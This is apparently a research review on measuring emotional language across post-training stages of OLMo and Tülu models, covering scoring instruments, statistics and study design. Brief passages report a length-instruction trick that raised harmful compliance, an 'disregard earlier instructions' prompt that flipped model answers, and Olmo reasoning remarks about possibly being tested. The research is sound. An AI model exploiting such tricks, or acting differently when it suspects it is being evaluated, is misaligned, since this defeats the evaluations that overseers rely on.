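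A long failed task might frustrate a model even without criticism, so tests for distress need a control. When Soligo and colleagues replaced every rejection with a neutral message, scores stayed flat at about 1.7 on the puzzles and 0.2 on ordinary questions. On ordinary questions, no model in their study reached a score of 5 before the third turn, so shorter conversations would miss the effect.

The prompt design also has to account for refusals, since a refusal reveals little about a checkpoint's emotional tone. "My dog died today" is unlikely to draw a refusal, but adding "and I don't see the point of going on" brings in safety training, so messages of that kind belong in a separate set. Piloting every prompt on every checkpoint helps identify others that draw refusals, which should move to the same set. The decision to move a prompt has to depend on its refusal rate and never its emotion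 score, or the selection will bias the result.

It's better to correct for reply length when scoring than to add a length limit to the prompt. A limit would keep replies comparable, but it can also change one checkpoint's behaviour and not the previous one's. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on harmful requests. Both nearly always refused the plain requests. When a request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", the DPO checkpoint complied about 7% of the time, while the SFT checkpoint almost never did. This result is about harmful compliance, not emotion, but a similar effect on emotional language would distort the measured difference between stages.

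Automated interviewers have a similar drawback, because each checkpoint gets a different conversation. In addition to fixed prompts, Soligo and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model improvises up to 20 turns of conversation to draw emotion out of another. This is a good way to find behaviour nobody thought to test for, but it is less suited to measuring differences between stages.

### What each instrument measures

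The simplest way to score emotion is to count how often words from a list, such as "heartbroken" or "frustrated", appear. This takes little compute, anyone can repeat it exactly, and it works on millions of training examples as easily as on replies. But it ignores context, so "I'm not frustrated" and "frustration is common after surgery" both count. It also depends heavily on whose vocabulary went into the list. Soligo and colleagues compared the words in each model's most frustrated replies with those in its least frustrated ones. Gemma's distinctive words included "struggling", "breath" and "myself", Gemini's included "unacceptable", and those of Olmo 3.1 were nearly all about fractions. A list built from one checkpoint's output will tend to undercount emotion at the next if the wording has changed.

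Qiu and colleagues scored replies with an emotion classifier, a model that assigns text to categories of emotion. It was trained on GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 categories, including neutral. They split long replies into chunks of up to 510 subwords (word pieces) and averaged the category probabilities across chunks, weighting by length. Their intensity score is the highest probability among the non-neutral categories. It measures the classifier's confidence that an emotion is present, which isn't quite the same as how strong the emotion is, so "I'm a bit sad" might score as high as a paragraph of despair.

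Averaging also lowers the scores of long replies. For example, if a reply's first chunk is a condolence that scores 0.6 for sadness, and a second chunk of equal length gives practical advice and scores 0.02, the whole reply scores 0.31. The same condolence on its own would have scored 0.6.

Valence and arousal regressors predict numbers instead of categories. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained one on EmoBank, a collection of text that people rated on both scales. They tested it with the concordance correlation coefficient:

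$$\rho_c = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

Here $x$ is the human ratings, $y$ is the predictions, $\rho$ is their Pearson correlation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. The coefficient is 1 only if the predictions match the ratings exactly, and it falls if they are too high, too low or too bunched together. The regressor scored 0.79 for valence but only 0.55 for arousal. Anthropic's results on Claude suggest that post-training lowers arousal more clearly than it moves valence, so the regressor is weaker on the scale where a shift seems more likely. Kim and Khalid found the same pattern with a second regressor, but they used a single corpus and no human raters.

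In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to write at a requested valence between −1 and 1, then measured the valence of what it wrote. Requested and measured valence had a correlation of 0.94, but the slope was only 0.26, and a request for the most positive tone possible produced text at about 0.19. Correlation shows whether the tone moved in the right direction, but not how far. Kim and Khalid add that word lists have the same limitation. Two checkpoints' replies to the same prompts could correlate almost perfectly in warmth even if one checkpoint were four times as warm as the other. Stage comparisons should therefore use average warmth.

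LLM judges can take context into account and follow a written definition of each kind of expression. Soligo and colleagues prompt their judge to quote the single passage that expresses the most negative emotion, then rate that passage from 0 to 10. The language must be explicitly emotional, and spending a long time on a task doesn't count. Requiring a quotation is a good idea because a person can check it.

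The published examples still suggest that the judge scored some replies too high and others too low. Olmo 3.1's highest-scoring reply to an ordinary question got a 5, but the excerpt shown is technical advice on fonts with the stray phrase "unbearable text mode". A reply to a puzzle got a 4, and its excerpt includes "Now desperation: try using division". The judge may have been reacting to something outside these short excerpts. The error is clearer in a reply that scored 0 even though it claims a negative feeling, saying "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

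The rubric can also introduce bias. In the Petri experiments, the rubric for fear lists hedging, cautious language and requests for clarification among its markers. Post-training often teaches an assistant to hedge, so a checkpoint could score higher on fear after SFT simply because it had learned to qualify its answers.

Human raters measure how a text comes across to a person, which is what matters to users, but they often disagree. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, 72 participants rated how they would experience each scenario, with about 3.7 usable ratings per question. The reliability of the averaged ratings, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.441, where 1 would be perfect. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.18 for a single rater, and about 19 raters per item to reach 0.8. Judging the tone of a written reply is probably easier than imagining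 one's own feelings, so 19 is likely an overestimate. Averages over many items were much more consistent. When the researchers split participants into random halves, the two halves' average profiles for each emotion correlated at 0.911. A stage difference is also an average over many replies, so random disagreement mostly cancels out, though any bias shared by all the raters would remain.

Qiu and colleagues had eight annotators rate how similar pairs of replies were, and the same design would work for rating emotion. They repeated some pairs in reverse order, and included pairs of identical replies to check that annotators were paying attention. No annotator's second rating differed from the first by more than one point on a five-point scale, so individual annotators were consistent even when they disagreed with one another.

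### How much agreement between judges is enough

To check their judge, Soligo and colleagues drew 260 replies at random and had GPT-5-mini rescore them with the same prompt. The new scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.792 with the originals, and 78% were within one point. They describe this as strong agreement. It is decent evidence that the scores don't depend on the quirks of one model, but weaker evidence that the scores are right.

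Both judges are language models following the same instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement. The squared correlation is 0.63, so more than a third of the variation in one judge's scores is not explained by the other's. The two scores differed by two or more points on about one reply in five. Even a small disagreement can affect a measure such as "share of replies scoring 5 or more" by moving a reply across the cutoff. If a checkpoint's true rate is 1%, misjudged replies could easily make up most of those counted.

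Agreement within one point is often weaker than it sounds. When Qiu and colleagues' annotators rated similarity of meaning on a five-point scale, 81.5% of paired ratings were within one point, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.329. Staying within one point is harder on a scale from 0 to 10, as long as the scores spread across it. But in a random sample of replies, many will probably score close to 0, and two judges can agree on those even if they disagree on the harder ones.

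For comparing stages, the average size of a judge's error matters less than whether the error changes between checkpoints. If one judge scores every reply two points higher than the other, the extra points cancel when one checkpoint's average is subtracted from another's. But if it adds those points only to heavily formatted replies, and DPO makes replies more formatted, the measured change from DPO will include the judge's bias. So agreement figures are most useful when a team reports them separately for each checkpoint, on a sample with enough high-scoring replies.

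### Errors that grow from stage to stage

The word "sorry" causes one of the most common errors. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a standard refusal, but a classifier that uses the GoEmotions categories can easily label it as remorse. Suppose 100 replies from a base model and 100 from its SFT checkpoint contain no real emotion, but the SFT checkpoint refuses 12 times and the base model never does. If the classifier labels every refusal as remorse, remorse appears to rise by 12 percentage points, and the researcher wrongly concludes that SFT made the assistant more contrite.

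Scorers should sort each "sorry" by use. It expresses no emotion in a refusal and empathy in "I'm so sorry about your dog". In "I'm sorry, I added that wrongly" it is a routine apology, which would score 1 or 2 out of 10 on the rubric of Soligo and colleagues. It becomes distress only when the self-criticism is stronger.

Dropping the refusals creates another problem, because the checkpoint that refuses most is then scored on a different, easier set of prompts. Qiu and colleagues dealt with this by analysing only prompts for which every model had at least 30 valid replies, which left 263 of the original 300. The same rule works for emotion, as long as denials of feeling don't count as refusals.

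Another error is attributing someone else's emotion to the model. "You must be heartbroken" contains a strong emotion word, but it expresses empathy for the user's emotion. "I wept at the harbour wall" may be spoken by a character in a story the user requested, so looking for "I" isn't enough to separate the model from its characters. The judge prompt in Soligo and colleagues includes only the reply, so the judge can't tell whether the user requested fiction. When they listed each model's most frustrated replies, they left out role-play and fiction prompts. A judge that sees the whole conversation could label the emotion in each quotation as the model's, the user's, a character's or nobody's. This error is likely to be worst for the base model, which often writes in the user's voice, so it will tend to exaggerate any drop in emotion after SFT.

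Reply length is the third problem, and preference tuning makes it worse. Xiao and Aranguri found that OLMo 2's DPO checkpoint writes longer replies to short greetings such as "Hi" than the SFT checkpoint does. SFT can lengthen replies too. When Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on calm, teacherly answers, its average reply to rejected puzzles grew from 447 words to 1,074, and they suspect the extra text gave it more chances to express emotion. Their DPO model's replies stayed about the same length, at 433 words, so length has to be checked separately for each lineage.

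An invented example shows why raw counts mislead. Suppose a checkpoint's typical condolence before DPO has 150 words, and afterwards it has 400.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | 3 | 6 |
| Total words | 150 | 400 |
| Emotion words per thousand | 20 | 15 |

The count of emotion words doubles while their rate falls by a quarter. Neither number shows whether the model became warmer. If the first 150 words are unchanged and the remaining 250 are practical advice with three more emotion words in them, the user gets the same comfort as before and some more. If the emotion words are instead spread thinly over all 400 words, the opening has become cooler. Scoring the first 100 words of each reply separately would distinguish the two cases.

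Judges that look for the single strongest quotation have a length problem of their own. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of containing something that scores 5 or more, independently of the others. The chance that a reply of $n$ sentences contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

which is about 10% for 10 sentences and 22% for 25. The share of high-scoring replies would more than double even though no sentence had become more emotional. Real sentences aren't independent, but the direction of the bias is the same.

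Even the total number of words depends on how they are counted. Soligo and colleagues split replies at spaces, which counts numbers and symbols as words. On the puzzles, about 49% of the items in the original Gemma's replies were real words, compared with 68.5% for the model trained on teacherly answers. Multiplying these shares by the average lengths gives very roughly 220 and 735 real words. By that count the replies grew more than threefold, compared with 2.4 times by the raw count.

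Before running their emotion classifier, Qiu and colleagues removed formatting marks, web links, tables and computer code. They calculated densities per 100 words and defined a word as an unbroken run of letters, with an apostrophe allowed inside. This is a good default for emotion, but Gemma's most distressed replies contain long runs of capital letters and crying emojis, so a team that strips everything except letters should count those separately first. Stock openings and endings such as "Great question!" and "I hope this helps" also need a separate label, as Qiu and colleagues gave them. Otherwise a checkpoint that learned a polite sign-off will seem to have become more caring.

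### A specification another team could repeat

The numbers below are suggestions for a first study of Tülu 3 8B, and a pilot may show that some of them should change.

1. Fix the models. Use Llama 3.1 8B as the base, then the three checkpoints that Ai2 names Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B. Record the snapshot hash of each, a code that identifies the exact version of the files, as *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) does for its own list of Ai2 checkpoints. That list also includes an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters that has a separate checkpoint partway through RLVR, which would suit a follow-up.
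2. Write 200 prompts: 40 for each of the four kinds of expression and 40 controls. Keep crisis messages and any prompt that draws refusals in a separate set. Put no length or style instructions in any of them.
3. Give all four checkpoints the same plain transcript, once with three flat examples in front and once with three warm ones. Run the three post-trained checkpoints again with their official template and no examples.
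4. For the distress prompts, supply the same scripted history to every checkpoint, followed by a neutral prefill of 20 tokens. Let the post-trained checkpoints also hold the conversation with their own earlier replies.
5. Sample 10 replies per prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, the settings Qiu and colleagues used, with one fixed limit on length. Without the extra distress conversations, this comes to 2,000 replies per checkpoint in each condition.
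6. Before scoring emotion, label each reply as a normal answer, a refusal, a continuation in the user's voice or incoherent text. Report the share of each and delete nothing.
7. Have an LLM judge read the conversation without knowing which checkpoint wrote the reply. Ask for separate scores from 0 to 10 for claimed feeling, emotional tone, empathy, distress and denial, each with a quotation and a note of whose emotion it is. Rescore 10% of the replies with a judge from another developer.
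8. Have three people score 300 replies, 75 from each checkpoint, spread evenly across the judge's range of scores. Include some repeated items. Report how closely the judge matches the human average at each checkpoint, and don't interpret a stage difference that is smaller than the change in the judge's error between the two checkpoints.
9. For each kind of expression, publish the average score, the share of replies at 5 or more, the score for the first 100 words, and the number of emotion words per reply and per thousand words. Alongside them, publish average length, the refusal rate, the prompts, the judge's instructions and every reply.

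## Assigning a shift to a stage

Once every checkpoint has a score, the first step in assigning a shift to a stage is to calculate each stage difference, which is the score after the stage minus the score before it. The numbers below are invented scores for the share of replies that contain a claimed feeling.

| Checkpoint | Replies with a claimed feeling | Stage difference | "Share" of the net change |
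|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | | |
| After SFT | 8% | −22 points | 116% |
| After DPO | 11% | +3 points | −16% |
| After RLVR (final) | 11% | 0 points | 0% |
| Net change | | −19 points | 100% |

SFT's share of the net change is −22 divided by −19, or 116%. It exceeds 100% because SFT removed more than the net change and DPO then restored some. The share is hard to use because it also depends on the DPO step. In a second lineage with the same SFT step and a DPO step of +20, the net change would be −2 and SFT's share would be 1,100%. If DPO had restored all 22 points, the share would be undefined.

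Shares also depend on the scale. Statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes usually use log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On that scale, the SFT step is −1.60 and the DPO step is +0.35, so SFT's share of the net change is 128%. Adding the absolute sizes of the steps (25 points in total, 88% of it from SFT) avoids shares above 100% or below 0%, but it counts random variation as change. It's better to publish the level at every checkpoint and the differences in points, and leave shares out.

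### How much of a step could be chance

Suppose each percentage in the table comes from 500 independent replies. The standard error of the DPO step is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times 0.92}{500}+\frac{0.11\times 0.89}{500}}\approx 0.0185$$

and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points. The DPO step therefore lies somewhere between −0.6 and +6.6, and the data can't tell it from zero. The SFT step, −22 ± 4.7, is safe. The RLVR step of 0 has an interval of ±3.9, so RLVR could have raised or lowered the rate by almost four points without the study noticing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 8% to 11%, a researcher would need about 1,500 independent replies per checkpoint.

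Two neighbouring differences also share a checkpoint, so they share its sampling error. If the SFT sample is one point too low by chance, both SFT's drop and DPO's recovery look one point larger. Chance alone therefore tends to make it look as if SFT removed emotional language and DPO restored some of it, so a small rebound after a large drop is suspect. Sampling the SFT checkpoint twice and using one sample for each difference removes this problem.

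The assumption of independence usually fails too, because a study normally collects several replies to each prompt and those replies resemble one another. With $m$ replies per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between replies to the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 50 prompts with 10 replies each and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 4.6. The 500 replies then carry about as much information as 109 independent ones, and the interval on the DPO step widens from ±3.6 to ±7.8 points.

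Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can recover most of that loss. "What was the hardest part of your week?" may draw many claimed feelings at every checkpoint, while a request to describe a harbour draws almost none. Comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt cancels these large differences. For prompt $i$, $d_i$ is the rate after DPO minus the rate after SFT. The stage difference is the mean of the $d_i$ over $K$ prompts, and its standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{K}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. If the prompts' rates at the two checkpoints correlate at 0.8, the interval in the example shrinks from ±7.8 back to ±3.5.

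With rates near zero and only a few dozen prompts, the textbook formula is rough. Bootstrapping estimates the interval from the data instead:

1. Draw 50 prompts at random from the 50 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take its replies from every checkpoint together.
3. Recompute all the stage differences from this resampled set.
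4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each difference.

The interval should come from resampling prompts, because resampling individual replies would again treat the 500 replies as independent and make the interval too narrow. Keeping each prompt's replies together across checkpoints preserves the pairing. Recomputing every difference from the same draw shows how often a larger drop from SFT coincides with a larger recovery from DPO. The interval covers variation from the choice of prompts and from sampling, but not variation between training runs.

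### One stage label covers several changes

A stage difference measures the combined effect of everything a developer changed between two checkpoints, which is usually several things. Moving from SFT to DPO replaces both the data and the objective, and usually the batch size and learning rate as well. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, re-ran the DPO stage of Ai2's 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, then replaced one component at a time and measured leverage, which is how much more an update shifts the model's next-word predictions than a random weight change of the same size. Replacing the released loss lowered leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3, and replacing the released data lowered it by a factor of 1.8, but the loss had its full effect only at the released batch size of 128. Leverage doesn't measure tone, but the result makes it hard to attribute "the DPO effect" to preferences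 alone, and only retraining can separate the parts.

Changes between base and SFT are also hard to interpret because SFT teaches the model to answer at all. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) counted invented references at each stage of three model lineages. The base version of OLMo 2 13B cited something in 5.3% of its replies, compared with 54.9% after SFT, so its rate of invented references was low partly because it hardly cited anything. Similarly, a base model that rarely produces a coherent reply will rarely produce a coherent claim of feeling. If both become more common after SFT, the increase in claims of feeling combines the new ability to reply coherently with any new tendency to claim feelings.

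### The same stage after a different history

Each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so a single sequence of stages can't separate what a stage does from what it inherits. To address this, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models along five different paths. They started from three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and taught them to answer multiple-choice survey questions for which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differ. Every path began with SFT. One ended there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that scores several of the model's answers to a prompt against one another. Ai2 used a method of this type for Olmo 3's RL stage.

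In the main experiment, models trained on a balanced mixture of the two groups' answers in the stages before the last, so most reached the last stage with little preference. The last stage used a mixture that ranged from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. Liu and colleagues measured how far each model overshot its mixture. If 70% of the examples favour one group and the model sides with that group on 85% of the questions where it sides with either, the overshoot is 15 points.

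| Path | Average overshoot (points) | Range over nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

Swapping the order of DPO and GRPO changed the average overshoot about threefold, and the path ending in DPO overshot more in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three attributes (party, education and religion). GRPO after SFT alone also gave about twice the overshoot of GRPO after SFT and DPO. So GRPO had no single effect here, even with the same questions and the same reward. The averages are calculated from the score that Liu and colleagues give for each combination, all on questions whose paraphrases appeared in training.

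Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has less effect after DPO because DPO makes the model so confident that most of the answers it samples are identical. The rewards then hardly differ, so GRPO has little to learn from. DPO doesn't depend on sampled answers, so running it after GRPO doesn't weaken it in the same way. Liu and colleagues' confidence measurements fit this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

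They also tested whether a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught. They further trained eleven Llama models, whose agreement with Democratic answers after SFT ranged from 0% to 99%, on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to an even split when the new mixture was close to balanced. DPO on a balanced mixture left them near where they started, and the more lopsided models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach an even split. When both DPO and GRPO followed SFT, some models did not reach an even split under any final mixture. With DPO first, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models. With GRPO first, the counts were 3, 7 and 0.

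Two models can also reach the same score in different ways. Some Llama models that leaned Democratic after two stages had been neutral after the first, while others had already leaned Democratic. When a prompt told the models to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer, those that had been neutral switched on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for the others.

These results come from choices between numbered options, not emotional language, and the models partly learned the numbering. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the models' preference usually reversed too. Ordinary chat replies also aren't choices between two fixed answers, so the effect sizes won't carry over. The dependence on the order of the training methods probably will, because it comes from how the methods train rather than what the questions are about. In the invented example,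 the +3 for DPO is its effect on a model that already claimed feelings in only 8% of replies. The same pairs could have moved a model at 30% by a different amount, or in the other direction.

### A released checkpoint is one training run

If Ai2 ran the same DPO stage again with the data in a different order, it would get a slightly different model. The bootstrap can't measure that variation, because every resampled reply comes from the same model.

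Liu and colleagues repeated all five paths for the party questions with two more random seeds, which changed the order of the data and other random choices in training. Across the three seeds, the typical standard deviation of a model's agreement score ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the base model and the path. DPO straight after SFT was among the least variable paths, at 1.2 to 2.3 points. GRPO straight after SFT had a standard deviation of 6.4 points on two of the three base models, perhaps because it trains on answers that the model samples at random.

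Suppose the rate of claimed feelings after DPO also varied by 2.3 points between runs. The interval on the DPO step in the first example, with 500 independent replies, would grow from ±3.6 to about ±5.8 points. Collecting more replies would reduce only the sampling error, so even with unlimited replies the interval would still be about ±4.5 points, and a 3-point step would not stand out from run-to-run variation.

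There is some evidence that a released stage is repeatable. Shiromani re-ran the full DPO stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using the published recipe and two different data orders. The re-runs moved the weights by a distance within 1% of the released model's, and their leverage was within 4% of the released model's. But two runs could move the weights equally far and still produce different language, and neither figure would show it. Scoring the replies of both re-runs for emotion would test this directly.

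The released checkpoint may also be atypical, since Tülu 3's SFT models are the best of several seeds by benchmark score. If seeds with better benchmark scores are also terser, the published SFT difference will be biased towards terseness.

### Checkpoints from inside a stage

Checkpoints from within a stage can show whether a behaviour jumped in the first few steps, grew steadily, or rose and then fell. For the 32B Think model, Ai2 made two RL checkpoints into releases and has also published others, including some from SFT.

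In 2026, researchers used Olmo checkpoints to trace remarks in the model's written reasoning that it might be in a test. Olmo 3.1 makes such remarks nearly twice as often as Olmo 3, although the two differ only in how long RL ran. The researchers sent each checkpoint the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests from five safety benchmarks and collected eight replies to each request. An LLM judge flagged any reply in which the model explicitly considered in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation.

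| Stage | Checkpoints sampled | Remarks about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Five, up to step 656,000 | About 1.2% of reasoning passages at the last one |
| SFT | Several within the stage | High from early on, then a mild decline |
| DPO | One, at the end | Sharp fall |
| RL | Ten, from step 50 to step 2,300 | Up about 1.5 times on average, and 2 to 2.5 times on one benchmark |

SFT introduced the habit, DPO suppressed it and RL built it up again, so the extra remarks in Olmo 3.1 come from the longer RL run. A study with only the stage endpoints could have found the same direction of change in each stage. The intermediate checkpoints also show that the rate peaked before SFT ended, so the endpoint understates the effect of SFT, and that the size of the RL difference depends on where Ai2 stopped training. The rise during RL wasn't smooth, but the rate rose and fell together across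 the five benchmarks. Sampling noise would be separate for each benchmark, so these shared movements suggest that the model itself was fluctuating. A stage difference measured at step 750 or step 2,300 therefore depends slightly on chance.

The researchers handled two of the problems described above. Each point on a large benchmark's curve is based on 100 requests with eight replies each, and they estimated the effective sample size at about 200 rather than 800. For the base model, they reported the rate both over all replies and over only those with a marked reasoning section, because the share of replies in that format rose from 0% to 68% during pretraining. The rate of claimed feelings at a base checkpoint should likewise be reported both over all replies and over only those that answer as an assistant.

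DPO's effect is hard to explain from its training data. The researchers judged the training replies to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. The remarks occurred in 21% of the SFT replies, 8% of the preferred DPO replies and 1.6% of the rejected ones. These datasets were published for the 7B model, while the RL curve comes from the 32B. The SFT figure fits the rise during SFT. The preferred DPO replies contain more such remarks than the rejected ones, which would suggest a rise during DPO, yet the rate fell. The researchers proposed that the 8% rate in the preferred replies pulled the model down from the SFT level of 21%.

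The loss doesn't work like that in the simplest case. Suppose a reply either contains the remark or doesn't, and nothing else differs between replies. Pairs in which both replies match have no effect on the loss. If preferred replies contain the remark at rate $a$ and rejected ones at rate $b$, independently, the loss is smallest when the log-odds of the remark have changed by

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}$$

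This is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$, whatever the starting rate. With 8% and 1.6% the logarithm is about 1.7, so DPO should have made the remarks more common. Something outside this simple picture must have made them less common instead, perhaps the many pairs unrelated to safety or some other feature of the preferred replies that tends to exclude such remarks. Counting claimed feelings in the preferred and rejected replies is therefore a useful first check for emotion, but it can predict a change in the wrong direction. No similar count exists for RL, where the extra growth happened, because Ai2 hasn't published the replies the model wrote during that stage.

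### A confirmatory design across lineages

Tracing one lineage is a good way to form a hypothesis, but testing it requires several lineages and an analysis plan written before the data are collected. Naboulsi's study of invented references is the closest example for an emotion study to follow. It covers four checkpoints each of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Each checkpoint answered the same 900 questions under four prompt conditions, giving 43,200 replies in total. Before querying any model, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical formulas, exclusion rules, correction for multiple tests, and a title to use if the result was null.

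The analysis codes stage as a number $s$: 0 for base, 1 for SFT, 2 for DPO and 3 for the final model. Leaving out the terms for subject area, the model is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(y=1) = \beta_0+\beta_1 s+\beta_2 c+\beta_3\,s\,c+u_{\text{lineage}}+v_{\text{checkpoint}}+w_{\text{question}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the reply contains an invented reference, and $c$ marks the type of question. The last three terms let lineages, checkpoints and questions have different baselines, so that 3,600 replies from one checkpoint don't count as 3,600 separate pieces of evidence about a stage. $\beta_1$ is the general trend over stages. $\beta_3$ tests the registered prediction that the rise is steepest for questions about obscure but real works. Naboulsi registered five such tests and applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on.

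The general trend was large, with the odds of an invented reference rising by a factor of 2.41 per stage (95% interval 1.72 to 3.39). The registered prediction failed, and Naboulsi reports it as a null result. Without registration, a paper with a large main effect could easily have left the failed prediction out.

Coding stage as 0 to 3 is a poor way to assign shifts to stages because it assumes that every stage multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is what a study of stages wants to find out. When Naboulsi gave each stage its own coefficient, the odds were 10.0 times the base odds after SFT, 17.1 times after DPO and 17.0 times after the final stage. DPO therefore multiplied the odds by a further 1.7, and the final stage left them almost unchanged. The single slope multiplies the odds by 2.41 at every stage. This gives roughly the right endpoint, 14 times the base odds, but badly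 understates the effect of SFT and implies an effect for the last stage that the separate coefficients don't show. An emotion study should register the separate coefficients in advance as its main analysis, because running both tests and keeping whichever is significant raises the false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 9.75%.

The design's weak point was its small number of lineages. Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints from six model families, which gave a 97.5% chance of detecting the predicted effect before correction for multiple tests. With the 12 checkpoints collected, the chance was 73%, despite tens of thousands of replies. Adding three more checkpoints, including a fourth base model, raised it to 83%, and the prediction failed again. The original three lineages follow nearly the same recipe, so they provide fewer than three independent tests. For emotion, adding Zephyr or InternLM2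 would be more informative than adding another size of Tülu.

The scoring tool can also change during a study. Naboulsi's LLM judge classified 37% of the first 16,500 references as invented and about 49% of the rest, although the mixture of material had hardly changed. A statistical test found no sign that the change affected some stages more than others (p = 0.83). In a study that scored all the base model's replies first and all the final model's last, the same change would have looked like an effect of training. Shuffling the replies from all checkpoints together before scoring prevents this and takes little effort.

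## What released checkpoints show about supervised and preference tuning

No published study appears to score emotional language at every stage of an OLMo or Tülu lineage. Qiu and colleagues came closest by running an emotion classifier on replies from the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, but they were studying how much models' replies resemble one another. Other researchers have measured distress in base models and finished assistants, the values that five Olmo checkpoints favour, the judgements that six Olmo checkpoints make about emotional situations, and activity inside networks before and after tuning. Of these, only the distress study measures emotional language, and it compares only base models and finished assistants.

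### Distress in base models and finished assistants

Soligo and colleagues ran their prefill experiment on the base model and the assistant in three families: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and a 32B OLMo model. Each model continued the same 30 openings 50 times each.

The base models were much alike on the puzzles, where none averaged above 1.5 out of 10. They differed more on ordinary questions, where the openings stopped at the first emotional phrase. Averages there ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and 14% of OLMo's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's. After post-training, the Gemma assistant showed more frustration than its base model, while the Qwen and OLMo assistants showed less than theirs. OLMo's assistant was one of the calmest in the study, although its base model had produced the most distress on ordinary questions.

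The evidence for the rise in Gemma is weaker than that for the difference between families. On neutral openings, the Gemma assistant's 6% and its base model's 2% correspond to about 30 and 10 continuations out of 500 each. If the continuations were independent, the 4-point gap would have a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. But they come from only ten openings, and a single opening that produced distress in 30 of its 50 continuations could account for the whole 6%. The choice of openings also biases the comparison towards a rise, because Soligo and colleagues selected conversations in which the Gemma assistant had already expressed distress, with a score of 5 or more. Paraphrasing the openings doesn't remove this bias.

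The selection can't explain why Qwen and OLMo became calmer, but style might explain part of it. A base model tends to continue in the prompt's voice, whereas an assistant has learned its own voice and is more likely to drop an anguished opening that doesn't match it. To that extent, the prefill experiment measures how firmly post-training has fixed a model's style. Conversations without prefills avoid this problem because each assistant writes its own replies from the start. In eight-turn conversations about impossible puzzles, Gemma 27B reached a score of 5 more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

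Post-training may be better at preventing distress than at ending it. Soligo and colleagues cut off extremely frustrated replies 200 tokens before their end and had models continue them, and no model consistently returned to a calm tone.

They leave open what in OLMo's training suppresses distress. Ai2 has published the stages in between, so the experiment would be easy to extend. Running the same 30 openings through the Think SFT, Instruct SFT and DPO checkpoints would take 4,500 more continuations, half as many as the original experiment. Either SFT or DPO could be responsible. Olmo 3's Think SFT data is mostly mathematics, science and code, where despair is probably rare. But when Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, DPO reduced its distress and SFT didn't.

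### Values across five Olmo checkpoints

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed one lineage through every stage, but they measured values rather than emotional language. They define a value as a consideration that a reply favours, such as "trauma responsiveness" or "goal orientation". They put 43,960 questions to each of five checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B (base, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and the final model after reinforcement learning). Every question sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. For each value in a question, Claude Opus 4 wrote seven sample replies, ranging from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6). A judge model placed Olmo's reply on both scales, and the value with the higher score won that question.

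Sun and colleagues turned these wins into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value $i$ a score $\theta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Two values with equal scores each win half the time, and a gap of about 1.1 means the higher one wins three times in four. Each value appears in about 330 questions on average, which is a reasonable amount of data for estimating its score. The rank correlation between the scores before and after a stage measures how much that stage rearranged the ranking.

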